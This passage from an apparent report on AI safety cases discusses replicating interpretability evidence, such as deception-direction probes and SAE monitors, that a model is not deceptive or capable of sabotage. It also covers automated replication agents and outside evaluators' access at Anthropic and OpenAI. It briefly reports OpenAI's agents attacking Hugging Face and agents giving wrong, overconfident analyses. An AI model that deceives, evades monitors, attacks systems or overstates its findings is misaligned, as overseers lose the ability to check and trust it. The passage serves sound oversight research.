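The best protection is an argument that depends little on any one finding. If M's developer had used randomly drawn prompts from the start, then under the probabilities assumed above, learning that the direction did not represent deception would have lowered the probability of the top claim from about 0.99 to 0.90. With the prompts the developer actually used, the probability would have fallen from 0.95 to 0.50.

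Independent lines of argument are hard to build in practice. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about Anthropic's pilot sabotage report on Claude Opus 4, Bowman (2025) explains that the company had hoped to argue, on largely separate grounds, that the model was unable to commit catastrophic sabotage, would not intend to, and could not do so unnoticed. None of these arguments was strong enough by itself, because models could already do considerable harm if nobody was watching, the team could not rule out rare lapses, and the monitoring infrastructure was incomplete. The team instead defended a few dozen smaller claims and combined them for each of nine routes to catastrophe. It also found that a file-permissions problem nobody had been tracking was important to two or three of those routes, so arguments that looked separate had shared a weakness.

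Interpretability methods can share a weakness if researchers validate them on the same model organisms. Suppose an SAE-based monitor and a probe-based monitor have both passed such a validation. If the organisms resemble real misalignment, each monitor independently misses 20% of real cases. If they don't, each misses 80%. The developer thinks the organisms are 70% likely to be realistic.

| Methods in use | Chance that all of them miss |
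|---|---|
| SAE monitor | 38% |
| SAE monitor and probe | 22% |
| Both, plus a third method validated on the same organisms | 16% |
| Both, plus a method that misses 38% for unrelated reasons | 8% |

Treating the first two methods as independent would give 14% instead of 22%. The method in the last row is no better on its own than the others, but it reduces the risk far more because it doesn't depend on the organisms. Examining the training data might be such a method, but repeating the whole search for features on each organism would not be, because the organisms would still be the same.

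Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer who claims extra confidence from two sources of evidence should have to argue that the sources rely on sufficiently different mechanisms. For interpretability, that argument should cover the data, the method and the assumptions. An SAE and a probe trained on the same texts differ only in method, and both depend on the model representing deception in a form they can detect.

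### Agreeing on the terms of a replication

A developer can also decide, before relying on a finding, what would count as confirming it and what would count against it. The terms for M might be:

- A second team reimplements the steering study on M from the written description, with new prompts and several seeds.
- The team compares the direction with at least 50 unrelated contrastive vectors. If the direction beats all of them, *p* is 1/51, or about 0.02.
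- On every new version of M, the monitor has to catch at least 45 of 50 known lies. A monitor that really catches 80% would pass this test only about 5% of the time.
- If unrelated vectors produce more than half the drop, or the monitor misses its target, the developer withdraws the claim.

The thresholds are invented, but the developer has to set them before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to find a reason why an awkward control shouldn't count. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* describes a similar proposal by Hawkins and Ryan Conmy for safety cases in general. They pair each challenge to a claim with counter-evidence that engineers can monitor during operation, and with triggers that indicate a possible violation.

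Repeating one steering study should take far less time than Anthropic's first sabotage report, which took about six months and appeared well after Opus 4 itself. Bowman says most of the work on that report in the last several months was gathering information, which meant talking to hundreds of people. Developers who are short of time before a release need to repeat only the findings that matter most to the conclusion. They may already have suitable people, since Anthropic had a separate internal team check the report's facts and reanalyse many of its results. Barrett and colleagues recommend using internal challengers of this kind before bringing in outsiders, because people who build a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it.

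### What automated replication can do

AI agents could do some of this work. *The Story is Not the Science* describes MechEvalAgent, a system that examines a study's code and data as well as its written report. It checks whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether the code runs, and whether the findings extend to a new model, new data or a related task. The agent that repeats the experiments cannot see the original report, so it can't copy the published numbers. Another agent then compares the two sets of results.

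The researchers tested the system on 30 interpretability projects. In ten, AI agents tried to replicate established work; in another ten, AI agents answered open-ended questions; the last ten were code repositories by human researchers. Over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, often something mundane such as a missing software package. The system agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time. It found 67 of the 87 failures the evaluators found, and 51 they had missed. When it couldn't see the code, or couldn't run it, agreement fell to about 45% on average. The human evaluators needed an average of 2.2 hours per project, so even a manual check takes little time compared with preparing a safety case.

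The comparison has limits. The three human evaluators also co-wrote the study, and only one of them examined each project, so nobody knows how often two humans would have agreed. The researchers ran the system three times and counted a failure if any run reported one, which catches more problems but probably also produces more false alarms. Even with three runs, the system missed 20 of the 87 failures.

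Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, describe a system that proposes mechanisms, tests them and revises its hypotheses. To measure how reliably it carries out experiments, they had it try to reproduce 16 published papers, and human experts and Claude Opus 5 graded the attempts separately. They report that it was more reliable than Claude Code, a general coding agent, and an earlier automated scientist. This test of experimental skill does not establish that the papers' claims are true, because an agent could reproduce a study that lacks a control and repeat its mistake.

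The system's verification agent does address that problem. When an experiment supports a conclusion, the agent tests whether it still holds with a different method, dataset or model. In Wang and colleagues' four case studies, Claude Opus 4.7 powered the agents, and GPT-5.4, a model from another company, reviewed the results. Using a different model for review is a sensible precaution because copies of one model may overlook the same errors.

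Agents have been less reliable in at least one real investigation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outside researchers investigating the attack had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Investigating an attack differs from rerunning a study, but this case suggests that a person should check an automated replication before a safety case depends on it.

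### Access for outside researchers

People and agents outside the company cannot repeat a study on M without access to its activations. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that, without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators might soon struggle to verify rigorous claims about the risk of losing control of AI systems. Since then, two developers have given outsiders more access.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Withholding the architecture could obstruct a replication, because researchers need to know a model's layers and components before they can decide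 where to look. This would matter less if METR could use Anthropic's own interpretability tools.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the organisations may receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, depending on the assessment.

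| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Analyse model internals to monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models and data |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Only that run, for now |
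| Transluce, a research lab | Examine the quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |

None of these tasks is to replicate a particular interpretability finding. Goodfire's comes closest, but Goodfire may not be independent enough. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI had considered buying the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the extra help with interpretability but says the arrangement looks much like contract work. Mother Jones also criticises the terms as vague, since Goodfire says only that it will have "deep access". Goodfire's results could still be correct, but a regulator who wanted an independent replication would have good reason to ask someone else.

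A replication also needs details that written descriptions leave out, such as why the original team chose a particular layer, and the people who know them are employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team needs to involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with staff the company has not approved in advance. It also quotes a critic, Sydney Von Arx, who says none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

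Publication rights matter just as much. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic has since agreed that it cannot veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly. Even so, redactions could make a replication much less useful. For example, readers who learn that control vectors "had a similar effect", but not how many there were or how large the effect was, cannot judge whether the original finding failed.

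A developer who won't grant full access could still let an outside team submit code that runs on M inside the company and returns only agreed measurements. The team would never see M's parameters, but it could choose the prompts and the control vectors, the two choices that led the developer to a wrong conclusion about M.
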